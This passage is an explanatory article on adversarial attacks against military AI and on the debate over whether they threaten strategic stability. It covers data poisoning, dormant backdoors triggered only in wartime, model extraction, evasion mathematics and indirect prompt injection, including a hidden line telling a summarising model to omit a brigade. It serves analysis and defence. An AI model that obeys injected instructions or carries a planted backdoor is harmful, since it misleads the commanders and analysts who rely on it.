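# Attacks on military AI as a strategic threat

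## Military AI and how it can be attacked

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed a trained person, such as finding a vehicle in drone footage or drafting a plan of attack. Most of it now uses machine learning. Developers collect examples instead of writing rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs match the examples. This method works very well, but it has a weakness that ordinary software lacks. Because a model's behaviour comes from data, anyone who can influence the data it learns from or later processes gains some influence over the results.

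Adversarial machine learning is the study and practice of deliberately making such systems fail or leak information, and of preventing this. The field began with mundane targets. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes 2004 work on deceiving spam filters and a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that defeat neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition, and research has grown quickly since.

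Analysts disagree about how much attacks on military AI matter in war. Some call them a strategic threat, while others see a familiar security and engineering problem. Still others, including Chinese military theorists, are more interested in an opponent's AI as a target.

### What armed forces use AI for

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US Department of Defense, combines target recognition, sensor fusion and decision support. Its target recognition software detects objects in drone video. Its sensor fusion combines those detections with satellite imagery, troop records and supply data, so that staff work from a single picture, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Maven is also an AI decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and suggests assessments, targets or courses of action to a commander.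 Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that Defense Department officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury. That figure measures speed and does not show how many of the targets were correct.

Maven has spread far beyond targeting cells. In September 2026, a Pentagon official put its users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and in October the Marine Corps opened accounts to units at every level. Marines could previously use the system only on the Pentagon's secret-level network. They can now use it on any network they have clearance for, which is convenient but presumably also gives bad data more ways to get in.

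Many drones carry target recognition on board, so they can complete an attack without an operator. According to War on the Rocks (2026), a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement.

General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, reach the most people. More than 2 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models, in a single week, a senior official said in September 2026 (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The portal at first offered Google's Gemini. It later added ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Much of this use is for everyday work, but armed forces also use general-purpose models to gather threat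 intelligence and inform targeting decisions, according to War on the Rocks.

### Five kinds of attack

A machine-learning system goes through roughly three stages. Developers collect data, train a model on it (often starting from a model that somebody else trained), and deploy the model inside a larger system, where it processes new inputs. Developers later retrain some systems on data collected during use. Attackers have different opportunities at each stage.

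Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns or retrieves information, so that its later outputs are wrong. It mostly happens during data collection and training, though an attacker can also plant a false document in a store that a language model consults during use. In August 2026 the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. Because that data includes footage of enemy behavior, a Russian unit that knew which footage reached the training set could, in principle, behave misleadingly for months and teach the models a false pattern. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, calls this creating false precedent and gives the example of an attacker who circulates harmless code resembling a planned piece of malware, so that antivirus software learns to trust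 code like it.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker plants it before deployment by poisoning data, altering the training code or supplying a ready-made model, then triggers it during use. Lohn imagines a manufacturing company whose automatic ordering system has been corrupted so that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, only half the usual oil for tanks goes to Syria the following month. An adversary could then leave tanks in Syria short of oil by arranging such an order of screws. Lohn presents this as a case of data poisoning, which is one way to install a backdoor. Backdoors are hard to detect because the model performs normally on any test that does not contain the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some backdoors survive further training by the model's new owner.

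Model extraction means copying a model, or learning about it, by querying it. It happens while the model is in use, and the attacker needs only to observe its inputs and outputs. An army does a crude form of extraction when it sends cheap drones of various shapes towards an enemy's automated air defences and logs which ones the defences engage. Attackers can't make a perfect copy, but they can use a substitute that behaves similarly. Lohn estimates that a few hundred or a few thousand observations are enough to learn how a model works in some cases. Attackers usually extract a model to prepare for another attack, most often evasion.

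An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model misreads it, without changing the model or the network it runs on. Lohn gives the example of a crashed spy drone. An enemy who recovers it has a working copy of its recognition software, without needing an extraction attack, and can use that copy to design camouflage that fools other drones of the same type.

Finally, prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to separate it from attacks that a user types in directly, and they attribute it to the models' design, which takes in data and instructions through the same channel. For example, an intelligence analyst might have a language model summarise several hundred web pages about a border region, one of which contains a hidden line telling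 it to leave out any mention of a certain brigade. Researchers have already made web-connected chatbots suppress sources and give false summaries in this way. When the model is an agent that can send messages or run programs, the hidden line can also make it do those things.

### Why evasion is possible

Evasion can make an otherwise accurate model mislabel a photograph through changes that no human eye can detect. Lohn demonstrated this with a photograph of Healy Hall, a turreted building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence. After a series of tiny changes to the pixels, it labelled the picture a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence. Every version of the attack took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

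The explanation starts from how training works. Developers choose a loss function, L, which gives a small number when the model's output is right and a large one when it is wrong. Write x for an input, y for its correct label and θ for the model's parameters. Training searches for the θ that makes L small across the examples. The attacker leaves θ alone and searches for a change to the input, δ, that makes L large:

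maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The symbol δᵢ is the change to the i-th input, such as a pixel, and ε is the limit on each change, which the attacker sets low enough to escape notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put the problem in this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, but with a more general set of allowed changes. To test how hard it is to solve, they took five images, some of handwritten digits and some small photographs, and for each one started a standard search from 100,000 random points within the limit. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the loss was nearly the same each time. An attacker who can compute the slope of the loss therefore does not need a lucky starting point, at least on networks of that size.

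A linear classifier shows why small changes to an input can have a large effect. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and gives one answer if the total is above zero and another if it is below. Suppose a tank detector takes greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, so it has 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. Its weights average 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and one picture of a tank scores +1.0. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image.

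The best attack is to slightly darken every pixel with a positive weight and slightly lighten every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 on average, but all 10,000 add up to 2.0. The score falls from +1.0 to −1.0, and the detector reports no tank.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that the score can move by ε × m × n, where ε is the limit on the change to any one pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays fixed. Random noise moves the score far less because the changes mostly cancel. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the typical shift in the example is about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift from the calculated pattern. A detector that routinely copes with grainy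 footage can therefore still fail on an image that looks cleaner.

Whether the attack works depends as much on the starting score as on the pattern. If the tank had scored +3.0, the same attack would have lowered its score to +1.0 and the detector would still have reported a tank. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general rule that a small change can flip a linear classifier only where the score is small compared with the overall size of the weights.

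Modern networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the example applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers keep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. As evidence they offer an attack that treats the network as linear and, in one step, shifts every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with ε large enough for the changes to be visible but small enough to leave the digits legible, the attack caused errors on 99.9 per cent of images for a simple linear classifier and 89.4 per cent for a neural network. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews experiments that fit this theory badly, including evidence that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. A rival account holds that images contain faint patterns that tend to go with the correct label but mean nothing to people, and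 that models learn to rely on them. The attacks work whichever account is right, but the answer affects whether better training could eliminate them.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows the sign of every weight. Attackers can get the signs from captured hardware or approximate them through extraction. They can also design the altered image to fool a model of their own, and it will often fool the target too, because different models trained for the same task tend to make similar errors. With query access alone, recent methods typically succeed in fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. All of these methods assume much more control over the image than a soldier painting a vehicle has. The soldier can't set 10,000 pixels one by one, the vehicle may be muddy, and a drone may film it from any angle, so laboratory success rates are weak evidence of how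 well painted patterns would work in the field.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and older methods

The phrase "adversarial AI" has two meanings, which some official texts run together. In technical writing it refers to attacks on AI systems, of the kinds just defined. Elsewhere it refers to hostile use of AI. A threat report by the AI company Anthropic, summarised in War on the Rocks, covers the second kind, describing actors who use widely available models for cyber attacks, weapon development and influence operations. In those cases the AI does what the attacker wants, and the victim may own no AI at all. Some attacks would fit both meanings. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns, for example, that AI-generated imagery and forged documents could corrupt the data behind an opponent's decision-support system. The two meanings can be told apart by asking whose system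 fails, and whether it fails because it is a machine-learning system.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly limits its framework to attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to the architecture, training or operation of machine-learning models, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. The framework lists seven classes, including poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on the hardware that runs the model. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the platform that hosts a model to ordinary cybersecurity.

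Many older methods can defeat military AI without exploiting weaknesses in the model itself. Jamming a drone's radio link or satellite navigation can make it crash, even though its recognition model may still be working perfectly. A hacker with a stolen password can shut down a targeting server without attacking the model it runs. Decoys are harder to classify. An inflatable tank that fools both a human pilot and a detector is traditional deception, whereas a painted pattern that fools the detector but not a human is evasion. Many real decoys will fall somewhere in between, having worked against software that their makers never studied. Attackers can also combine methods, for instance by breaking into a network by conventional means to alter training data.

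How an attack on AI is defined affects both the size of the problem and the remedy. If every jammed drone and plywood tank counts, there will be a great many attacks, and the remedy for most of them will be better radios and more sceptical analysts. Attacks also differ in how much warning they give. An operator notices when a jammed drone goes silent, but a detector fooled by an evasion attack returns an ordinary answer, often with high confidence, so nothing prompts anyone to check it. That makes it difficult to establish whether an attack caused a failure, and who carried it out.

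### What makes a threat strategic

Military doctrine divides war into levels. The tactical level covers single engagements between units. The operational level covers campaigns, in which commanders move and supply forces across a theatre over weeks or months. The strategic level covers a state's aims, the resources it commits and its government's decisions, including whether to fight.

A pattern that hides one tank from one drone has a tactical effect. Lohn's missing tank oil would have an operational effect if it stalled an offensive. An attack becomes strategic when it changes the likely outcome of a war or pushes a government into a decision it would not otherwise have made. This could happen if the same flaw disabled detectors across a whole force in the opening days of a war, or if a single wrong assessment influenced a critical decision. Homeland Security Newswire reports that US forces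 nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system, working from signals intelligence and public data, led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The account describes an error and mentions no attacker. The boarding would have been a small tactical action, but one nuclear-armed state would have been acting on a false accusation against another. An enemy able to produce such errors on demand would have a kind of strategic weapon.

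Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, criticises the usual discussion for being limited to tactical uses and the ethics of autonomous weapons. Black is concerned with the military balance of power, and argues that AI may increase strategic instability by shifting the advantage between attack and defence and spreading capabilities to more actors.

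Strategic stability is a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by striking first or escalating. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where it depends on each side's confidence that its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. That confidence rests partly on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warnings and orders to nuclear forces. Because stability depends on what governments believe, a government that thinks it can blind an opponent's AI at the start of a crisis, or fears that the opponent can blind its own, has a reason to move early even if the attack would have failed.

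## The case for treating attacks on AI as a strategic threat

People who call attacks on military AI a strategic threat argue that a state whose forces depend on AI could lose a war, or start one by mistake, if somebody interfered with that AI. They think governments should plan for this as seriously as they plan for threats to their nuclear forces, though they don't claim that every fooled detector matters. They also argue that the mere possibility of an attack can do damage. If Estonia came to believe that Russia could blind British sensors, a British promise to help defend Estonia would already be worth less.

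A former official who led digital transformation at the CIA made the boldest version of the case in 2025 in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The official argued that the ability to protect AI from sabotage will shape the balance of power for decades, and that building the most capable AI gains a country little if an enemy can corrupt it. The essay calls this protective work "counter-AI", a term that usually means attacking an opponent's AI. Most of the official's examples are hypothetical, including a drone that mistakes patterned vehicles for civilian infrastructure. Government-sponsored researchers have made the case more carefully.

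### How governments took up the idea

This worry predates today's language models. In an early paper on AI and nuclear risk, researchers at RAND, a non-profit American institute that does much of its work for governments, reported that many experts feared an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. They also noted that deterrence would depend on what governments believed AI could do as well as on what it could actually do.

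In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, officially recognised attacks on AI as a threat. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the first chapter of its final report, lists five threats. Four involve an enemy using AI for propaganda, for harvesting personal data to target individuals, for faster cyber attacks and for biotechnology. The remaining threat is adversarial AI, by which the commissioners meant "manipulating, evading, poisoning, stealing, and biasing AI systems".

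The commissioners regarded attacks on AI as related to ordinary hacking but distinct from it, because AI gives attackers a way in wherever an organisation uses it, in banks as well as in weapons. They wrote that "the threat is not hypothetical", but their evidence was modest, consisting of documented attacks on commercial systems and a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine learning. They recommended a national framework for working out how an enemy could attack key government systems, and dedicated red teams, which are groups authorised to attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. A security engineer would recommend much the same. The commissioners' summary of the threat did not mention deterrence or escalation, which are now central to the strategic case.

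In March 2024 Britain's defence and foreign ministries jointly commissioned RAND Europe to study a broader question, the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI. The resulting report, *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), drew on about 200 publications and interviews with 54 officials and experts. The researchers had one month, and they name "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects as one of their most important findings.

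Black and colleagues leave attacks on AI off their list of ten priority issues, which includes deepfakes, AI-enabled repression and bioweapons in the hands of non-state groups, but they mention the subject in passing. They warn that any model inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could be open to adversarial attack, and they suggest that states might forbid AI built to target an opponent's NC3. They also describe how a state could use the possibility of sabotage as an alibi. If it sent a drone against another country's pipeline, it could blame a malfunction or interference by a third party, leaving the victim's allies arguing over how to respond.

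Their reasoning about belief matters more to the strategic case than these scattered warnings do. They argue that a government that believes AI has shifted the balance between attack and defence, even if it is wrong, may fear losing its weapons to a first strike and decide to use them while it can. A rival cannot easily correct the mistake, because nobody can judge a foreign AI system's capabilities by looking at it, and a software update may change them. A state could demonstrate its systems to deter opponents, but they would then know what to counter.

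By September 2026, RAND Europe's series of studies for the Foreign Office's Strategic Stability Programme included one devoted to attacks on AI, according to RAND's *Implications of emerging technologies on strategic stability*.

### RAND Europe's study of attacks on AI

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) covers attacks on AI in armed forces and in critical national infrastructure, such as power grids. Its starting point is that most researchers who study the strategic effects of AI assume the AI works as intended. Few people have asked how disrupting it would affect strategic stability, so proposals for governing military AI rarely address that case.

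The team analysed five scenarios to show the range of possible effects. RAND's public summary of the project gives the findings and recommendations but does not describe the scenarios or explain how the team chose them and drew its conclusions from them. Scenarios are a reasonable tool for a danger with almost no history. They can show that a sequence of events is coherent, and they often reveal a step that planners had missed, but they can't show how likely the sequence is. The summary contains no probabilities and no example of a crisis that an attack on AI has caused.

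The researchers' leading finding is that vulnerable AI systems undermine the credibility of British defence with both adversaries and allies, even when the vulnerability is only perceived. An adversary might take a British threat less seriously, while an ally might refuse to connect its networks to British ones. A hostile government could therefore gain by bluffing. If it announced that it had planted a backdoor in a targeting model that several NATO members share, the members would have to spend weeks checking. They might never be able to prove the model clean, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears.

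RAND's researchers also found that adversarial AI may shift the balance between attack and defence in the attacker's favour. The most likely reason is that an aggressor chooses when to attack and needs the defender's sensors to fail only for the opening hours, whereas the defender needs them to work every day. The advantage is uncertain because an invading army also needs AI to find targets, and the defender could interfere with that.

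The next argument, which has the firmest technical basis, is that attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary failures. Models fail without enemy interference because of fog, unfamiliar terrain or a type of vehicle missing from the training data. A detector that misses a column of tanks because of an evasion attack behaves much like one that misses it through ordinary fragility. The researchers conclude that the difficulty of telling the two apart, and then of establishing who was responsible, can lead to miscalculation and mistrust.

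A short calculation shows why the problem grows in a crisis. Imagine that an air-defence system misidentifies several aircraft, and that investigators find a clue which is four times as likely to appear after an attack as after an ordinary fault. The rule for updating a belief is:

odds of an attack after the clue = odds before the clue × 4

A government on good terms with its neighbour might have put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent before seeing the clue, which is odds of 1 to 9. The clue multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. A government that already expected war and started at 50 per cent would end at 80 per cent. Given the same log files, the first government would order a software check and the second would discuss retaliation. If the attacker made the failure look exactly like a fault, the multiplier would drop to 1, and each government would keep its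 original estimate.

The spread of cheap tools makes attribution even harder because it lets groups without state backing attack AI, which adds suspects. A state can also hide its own attacks among theirs.

Finally, the researchers warn about entanglement, the sharing of communications and control systems between conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker who meant only to confuse an opponent's conventional battle management could damage NC3 by accident, and the victim might mistake the damage for preparation for a first strike. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a companion study that RAND Europe released on the same day, supports part of this. It covers non-nuclear command and control (C2), the processes through which armed forces pass down orders, and finds that critical military functions now rely on commercial cloud services, satellites and undersea cables that defence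 ministries do not control. Greater connectivity also gives attackers more places to strike. However, entanglement comes from the shared infrastructure, so an ordinary hacker who shut down a shared satellite link would create the same danger without touching any AI.

RAND's researchers conclude that attacks on AI are a danger to strategic stability, and that governments should not leave them to cybersecurity and assurance specialists alone. Four of their six recommendations would be sensible even if attacks on AI were an ordinary security problem. Governments should share information with allies about incidents and techniques, review significant incidents afterwards, build expertise beyond technical teams, and make AI-enabled systems more robust, with recovery plans and fallback options. The other two recommendations depend on the strategic view. The researchers want governments to raise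 the subject in international talks on military AI. They also want governments to agree internally on red lines and responses, and to set up channels to competitors and adversaries so that they can ask about a suspected attack before acting.

### The Israeli memorandum on data poisoning

RAND Europe's summary is mostly about what happens between governments. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) gives the fullest strategic account of how an attack might travel from a public website to a commander's screen. The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv, published it in April as part of a project on foreign influence. The Israel National Cyber Directorate and the defence ministry's research and development directorate, known as MAFAT, support the project. Both would probably help to run any national defence against poisoning, so they have an interest in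 hearing that the threat is large, though this does not make the analysis wrong.

Hershkovitz pictures an AI system as a three-storey building to show that damage can spread from one storey to another. The data storey is at the bottom, where information enters. Above it is the algorithm storey, where training turns data into parameters, and at the top is the application storey, where people act on the model's output. The framework combines the military's tactical, operational and strategic levels with the layers software engineers use to organise a system, so that both professions can discuss the same diagram.

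An attacker could mislead a general without faking a photograph or breaking into a computer. Suppose a contractor labels satellite photographs of airfields for an intelligence agency, and somebody pays one of its workers to label a certain military transport aircraft as an airliner. A model trained on these labels learns the error. Eight months later, a general looks at a map on which an airfield full of military transports appears to hold only civilian aircraft.

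The top level is less clearly defined because Hershkovitz also includes deepfakes and automated propaganda, which are hostile uses of AI and may not involve an attack on a model.

The memorandum's most important claim is that an attacker can poison a model without access to protected systems. Hershkovitz argues that poisoning requires neither the break-in that a conventional cyber operation usually needs nor the audience that propaganda needs, because the victim collects the poisoned data in the normal course of work. Defence and intelligence agencies often take a public model and train it further on their own data. An enemy who has corrupted the public model, or the web pages it learned from, can therefore influence a classified model without entering a classified network. One corrupted source may also reach many agencies at once, and their analysts may be reading the same source, in which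 case human review fails too.

This argument is persuasive about how an enemy could attack, but less so about what the attack could reliably achieve. Someone who plants false pages on the open web does not know which developers will collect them, how those developers will filter their data, or whether the resulting model will reach a military user. An attacker who wants a particular army to misidentify a particular vehicle needs to know much more about that army's suppliers, and learning it may require the break-in that the method was supposed to avoid.

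Hershkovitz's four cases do not settle the matter, because all of them concern civilian data and only the Pravda case suggests state involvement. In 2016 users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, quickly changed its behaviour. In 2023 research on Wikipedia and on LAION, a large public collection of captioned images, showed how small changes to widely copied sources could enter training data. Pravda, a Russian-linked network of websites, has published manipulated material that developers of language models may later collect. A 2018 study showed that slight changes to medical data could distort a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

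Hershkovitz also cites an experiment in which small stickers made image-recognition models mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. This was an evasion attack on models that had not been poisoned, so it offers little evidence about poisoning. The memorandum is inconsistent about language models. According to its opening summary, poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but Hershkovitz later concedes that attacks on the training of deployed language models "remain largely theoretical".

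The memorandum's most distinctive idea is dormant poisoning, which means planting a backdoor in a model years before a war and choosing a trigger that does not occur in peacetime. Hershkovitz suggests a pattern painted on the enemy's vehicles, or a kind of radio interference that occurs only in combat. The model would pass every routine test and perhaps spread from one command to the next. It would then fail when commanders relied on it most, and the failure would look like ordinary error.

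Hershkovitz derives a "deterrence deficit" from this. A defender who has not found a backdoor cannot warn its owner against using it or punish the owner for planting it. But secrecy also constrains the owner, who cannot threaten anyone with a hidden backdoor without prompting a search for it. The backdoor is therefore useless for coercion and valuable only for surprise. The owner also cannot check that it still works. The victim may have replaced the model with a competitor's or retrained it, which some backdoors do not survive. A general staff would take a great risk by building an invasion plan around a backdoor.

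### The argument in six steps

RAND Europe and Hershkovitz start from different places, but their reasoning fits into one chain.

1. Dependence (mostly evidence). Armed forces rely on AI to find targets, interpret events and choose actions.
2. Vulnerability (laboratory evidence). An opponent can deceive, corrupt or copy that AI.
3. Low cost (argument, with some laboratory evidence). Attacking AI is much cheaper than building or protecting it.
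4. Doubt (mostly argument). Governments cannot be sure that their own systems are sound, or why one has failed.
5. Weaker deterrence (argument). Rivals and allies share the doubt, and take threats and promises less seriously.
6. Miscalculation (scenarios). In a crisis, corrupted information or a false suspicion of sabotage pushes a government towards a war it would otherwise have avoided.

Armed forces use AI heavily. Besides the spread of Maven, Britain has allocated more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, as War on the Rocks reports, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems, according to Homeland Security Newswire. But heavy use does not establish dependence, which means that an army can no longer do the job properly without the system. Speed is better evidence. A staff that chose more than 2,000 targets in 96 hours with Maven's help would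 presumably have chosen far fewer by hand. In the companion study, RAND's researchers also describe a slower kind of dependence, in which staff who rely on automated tools lose the professional judgement they would need when the tools fail.

Depending on an ally for military AI can also be a strategic problem, even if nobody attacks a model. Britain's military AI relies on American technology, and War on the Rocks describes anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" that would let Washington turn British systems off.

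Researchers have demonstrated many kinds of attack on machine-learning models and broadly agree that the models are vulnerable in principle. They disagree about how well the attacks would work in the field. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that many attacks meant to hide objects from military AI are infeasible to design and deploy.

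People who hold this view are most confident that attackers have the advantage. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* argues that attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than designing and training one, and that making AI more resilient frequently reduces its performance. The former CIA official in The Cipher Brief adds that an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to cover them all. Hershkovitz reports that as few as 250 poisoned documents, less than 0.001 per cent of the training data, can plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters.

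These comparisons set the cost of one attack against the cost of the whole system, but a general would want to know the cost of making a particular enemy system fail at a chosen time. The 250 documents are only a small part of that cost, which also includes finding out which model the enemy uses, gaining enough access to affect it, and preparing a second method in case the first fails.

Hershkovitz also argues that suspicion of poisoning does harm even when the system is clean, because commanders slow down, overrule the software or stop using it, and so lose the speed they bought it for. There is some evidence that poisoning is hard to rule out. Hershkovitz cites studies in which tools for detecting poisoned data did little better than chance at realistic levels of contamination. There is almost no evidence that commanders would react this way, and Hershkovitz lists organisations' responses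 to suspected poisoning among the subjects that still need research. People who work with software every day often trust it too much, so it is at least as plausible that commanders would keep using a corrupted system.

The argument about deterrence depends on what a rival believes. In December 2025, Shaza Arif applied it to Australia in The Forge, an Australian defence department website. Australia's strategy is deterrence by denial, which means persuading an opponent that an attack would fail. Arif argued that adversarial AI makes the information behind such judgements unreliable, for instance through spoofed radars and misclassified surveillance images.

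A simple model makes the logic clearer. A rival thinking of invading expects a gain of G if the invasion succeeds and a loss of L if it fails. If the rival puts the chance of success at q, invading looks worthwhile when

q × G > (1 − q) × L, which is the same as q > L / (G + L)

Suppose a rival would lose three times as much from a failed attack as it would gain from a successful one. It would then need to be more than 75 per cent confident of success to attack. Suppose also that it puts its chances at 70 per cent while the defender's AI works, and at 80 per cent if it can blind that AI on the first day. If it believes it can do so, deterrence fails, even though neither side has added a soldier or a missile. The same is true if the plan for blinding the AI would not have worked, because the rival acts on its own estimate.

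The invader's forces also use AI, and a ruler who worries that the defender has corrupted it will lower their estimate of q. Doubt about AI therefore weakens deterrence only when a rival's confidence that it can break the defender's systems outweighs its worry about its own. That could well be true of a country that uses little AI and faces one that uses a lot. If both armies use AI heavily, the effect might go either way, and a general distrust of AI might make both more cautious.

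The evidence that attacks on military AI could cause miscalculation consists almost entirely of scenarios and reasoning about them. Arif fears escalation "not by intent but by maliciously injected error". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) describes two ways AI could make such an error more dangerous. Non-nuclear uses of AI may shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and opaque recommendations from a decision-support system can bias a leader towards acting. An attacker who planted false information would benefit from both, because leaders would have little time to question it.

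The closest real event is the American plan to board a Chinese ship that an AI system had wrongly linked to Iran's nuclear programme. No adversary caused the error, and the boarding never took place. The case shows that a mistaken output can get far up a chain of command, but also that somebody can stop it, which people who tell the story as a warning tend to leave out.

An argument with six successive steps is fragile. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time. Defenders of the strategic view have two good replies. First, a one-in-four chance of a danger that could end in war between nuclear powers is far above the level at which governments normally take precautions. Second, the danger can arise without all six steps. If a rival believes that it can disable an opponent's AI, or a government wrongly believes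 that a rival has done so, deterrence can weaken and a crisis can escalate even if no attack would have worked. Evidence that the attacks usually fail would weaken the argument only if governments knew about it and believed it.

If perceived vulnerability causes the damage, then an official report announcing that a country's AI is vulnerable causes some of it. RAND's recommendations partly avoid this by favouring information-sharing with allies and private channels to adversaries. But a government that wants money and attention for the problem has to describe it in public, where rivals will read it.

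## The view that it is a security and engineering problem

Some analysts regard attacks on military AI as the same kind of problem that computer security specialists have handled for decades, such as hostile inputs, corrupt suppliers and theft. They think an army should protect its models much as it protects its radios and personnel files. It should test them rigorously, train its staff, and keep a backup method in case a model fails, none of which requires a theory of deterrence.

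One good argument for this view is that attacks on military AI resemble threats that armed forces already guard against. Data poisoning resembles tampering with records, a backdoor is sabotage by a supplier, model extraction is a form of espionage, and evasion developed from camouflage. Another is that attackers usually choose the easiest route. Someone who can trick a contractor into handing over a password has little reason to spend months calculating a pattern that hides a tank. Specialised defences for models are therefore a poor use of money while contractors still fall for fake emails.

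### The Atlantic Council study

Kunertova (2026) makes the fullest case for this view in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, which also paid for it. The aim was to find out how adversaries might counter NATO's AI over the next decade.

The project began with desk research and expert interviews. Policy specialists and scholars then tested the results at a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington, where they discussed one case about autonomous weapons and another about a decision-support system. Participants may not reveal who said what. Finally, Kunertova wrote a set of possible futures. In the one Kunertova considers most plausible, AI gives armies a real advantage without making their rivals more fearful, and NATO keeps the risks manageable through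 good security habits and a reliable power supply.

These methods collected informed opinion and did not include attacks on a working system, so the findings show what experts expect to happen but not how often it would. RAND Europe also relied on scenarios but was more concerned, so the two studies differ more in judgement than in data.

Kunertova's central claim is that putting AI into military systems creates no vulnerabilities that differ in kind from existing cyber risks. The argument starts from an AI system's need for data, algorithms and computing power. An enemy can mislabel training data or feed false signals to a drone's sensors. It can steal a model's weights by hacking or espionage. It can also interrupt the supply of chips, or sabotage a data centre's cooling system so that the computers shut down.

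The interviewees and workshop participants thought an enemy was most likely to blind the sensors on surveillance aircraft and satellites, spread misinformation that fits no pattern the software has learned, cut undersea cables, and spy on suppliers' laboratories. Of these, only the misinformation exploits the way a model processes data. Cable cutting is an old tactic that Britain used against Germany in the first days of the First World War.

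This is good evidence that an enemy who wanted to stop NATO's AI from working would probably begin with old methods. It is weaker evidence about attacks that exploit machine learning itself, because Kunertova counts almost any way of disabling an AI system as an attack on AI, so most attacks are bound to look familiar. If the definition covered only evasion, poisoning and other methods that work because the target learned from data, only one of the likely actions would qualify, and it would be harder to tell whether such attacks are new.

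Kunertova was surprised to find that people were the most vulnerable part of an AI system, followed by data and algorithms, with computing power last. Staff fall for emails tailored to them, trust confident-looking output too much, and lose skills they have handed over to machines. The ranking is plausible, though it would probably be the same for a bank or a hospital, since people operate every computer system. This similarity supports Kunertova's argument, because it suggests that the first things to fix in military AI are the human weaknesses that security officers already try to fix everywhere else.

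Kunertova argues that attacks on AI differ from older cyber risks in their consequences. If a unit cannot fight without its AI, a successful attack on that AI may justify a harsher response than the usual exchange of cyber attacks. Complicated systems also break down by themselves, and their operators may struggle to tell a breakdown from foreign interference. RAND Europe found something similar.

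The remedies are mostly practical. Kunertova wants NATO to teach commanders what models can and cannot do, and to rehearse a backup way of passing information. Staff should check data before it enters a decision-support system. They should also keep a clear boundary between training a model and using it, so that they can isolate poisoned data before it spreads. NATO should limit how many people can access a model's parameters, and run data-poisoning drills with its suppliers. Exercises should include degraded sensors and manipulated inputs, so that troops learn to question a model's output without losing speed.

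### What security agencies ask of an operator

Government security agencies had taken a similar approach before Kunertova wrote. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has told organisations that its usual cyber security fundamentals still apply to machine learning. Its framework for attacks on models helps organisations work out which threats matter to a particular system. According to Digital Watch, it matches seven classes of attack with eight possible attacker goals, such as degrading a model's performance, avoiding detection, extracting data or reaching the wider network.

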